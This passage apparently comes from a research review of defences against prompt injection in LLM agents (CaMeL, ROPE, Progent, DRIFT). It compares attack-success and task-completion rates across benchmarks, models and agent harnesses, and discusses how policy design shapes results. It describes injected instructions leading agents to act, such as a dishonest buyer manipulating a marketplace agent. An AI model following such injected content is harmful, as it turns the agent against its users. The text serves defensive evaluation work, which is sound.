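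Resistance to ordinary injections also doesn't fully protect a model against near-task ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant of the five models in *Beyond Instruction Override*, yet 11.1% of attacks on it succeeded when it had no defence.

Attack success also depends on the program that runs the model. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against their simple shell agent and reran them in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, each with the same model as before. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) succeeded again. In Codex, the share was 21.2% with GPT-4o-mini, 16.0% with GPT-5.4 and 9.3% with GPT-5-Nano. Part of this drop may be chance, since some attacks that worked once would fail on a second try even in the original program, but a success rate measured in one program is still a poor predictor of the rate in another.

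### Results side by side

The table gives each rate without the defence, then with it. The rows shouldn't be used to rank the systems, because the tasks, models, attacks and software versions all differ. The most useful comparison is within a row, followed by comparisons between systems tested under exactly the same conditions. An asterisk marks task completion measured under attack, and the other completion figures come from runs without an attack.

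| Design | Test conditions | Attack success | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, adaptive attacks, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 0% | 66.7% → 26.3% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, adaptive attacks, GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% → 1.8% | 77.2% → 52.6% |
| CaMeL, adapted | Near-task cases, fixed attacks, five models | 17.0% → 1.3% | 95.3% → 13.3% |
| CaMeL-style gate | Shell commands, fixed attacks, GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% → 43.0% | 54.0% → 31.5%* |
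| ROPE | AgentDojo, adaptive attacks, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 4.4% | 66.7% → 59.6% |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, adaptive attacks, GPT-4o-mini | 59.1% → 2.9% | 46.7% → 43.3% |
| Progent | AgentDojo, stock attack, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1%* |
| Progent | AgentDojo, hand-written adaptive attack, Qwen2.5-7B | not tested → 2.6% | not tested → 25.8%* |
| Progent | AgentDojo, adaptive attacks, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 7.7% | 66.7% → 63.2% |
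| Progent | AgentDyn, adaptive attacks, GPT-4o-mini | 59.1% → 12.7% | 46.7% → 6.7% |
| Progent, adapted | Near-task cases, fixed attacks, five models | 17.0% → 15.4% | 95.3% → 74.9% |
| Progent, shell version | Shell commands, fixed attacks, GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% → 43.0% | 54.0% → 17.0%* |
| DRIFT | AgentDojo, adaptive attacks, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 6.4% | 66.7% → 49.1% |
| DRIFT | AgentDyn, adaptive attacks, GPT-4o-mini | 59.1% → 7.7% | 46.7% → 18.3% |
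| DRIFT, adapted | Near-task cases, fixed attacks, five models | 17.0% → 7.0% | 95.3% → 88.9% |

Reasoning–action correlation has no row because none of these studies tested it.

Progent's results range from a large reduction in attacks with almost no loss of utility to no clear reduction with a heavy loss. Differences in the rules, rather than in the program that enforces them, probably explain much of that range. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o write Progent's rules, as its developers did. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, the model running the agent also wrote the rules, and task completion ranged from 63.3% with DeepSeek V3.1 to 86.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

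CaMeL depends even more on who writes its policies. On AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues used the policies CaMeL's developers had written for those tasks. For the near-task cases, they wrote their own, which required important arguments such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. Completion was 23.2% in the software project but 5.8% in the marketplace, perhaps because settling a dispute means relying on what buyers and sellers wrote. A team that knew the marketplace well might write policies that allow more of this work, though each exception would also give a dishonest buyer more opportunity to manipulate the agent.

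The choice of planning model also affects how many tasks an agent completes. CaMeL completed twice as many AgentDojo tasks with GPT-5.4-mini as with GPT-4o-mini, presumably because the newer model writes better programs. Better planning should keep raising the number of completed tasks, but it shouldn't help with tasks whose steps are in a document the planner hasn't read.
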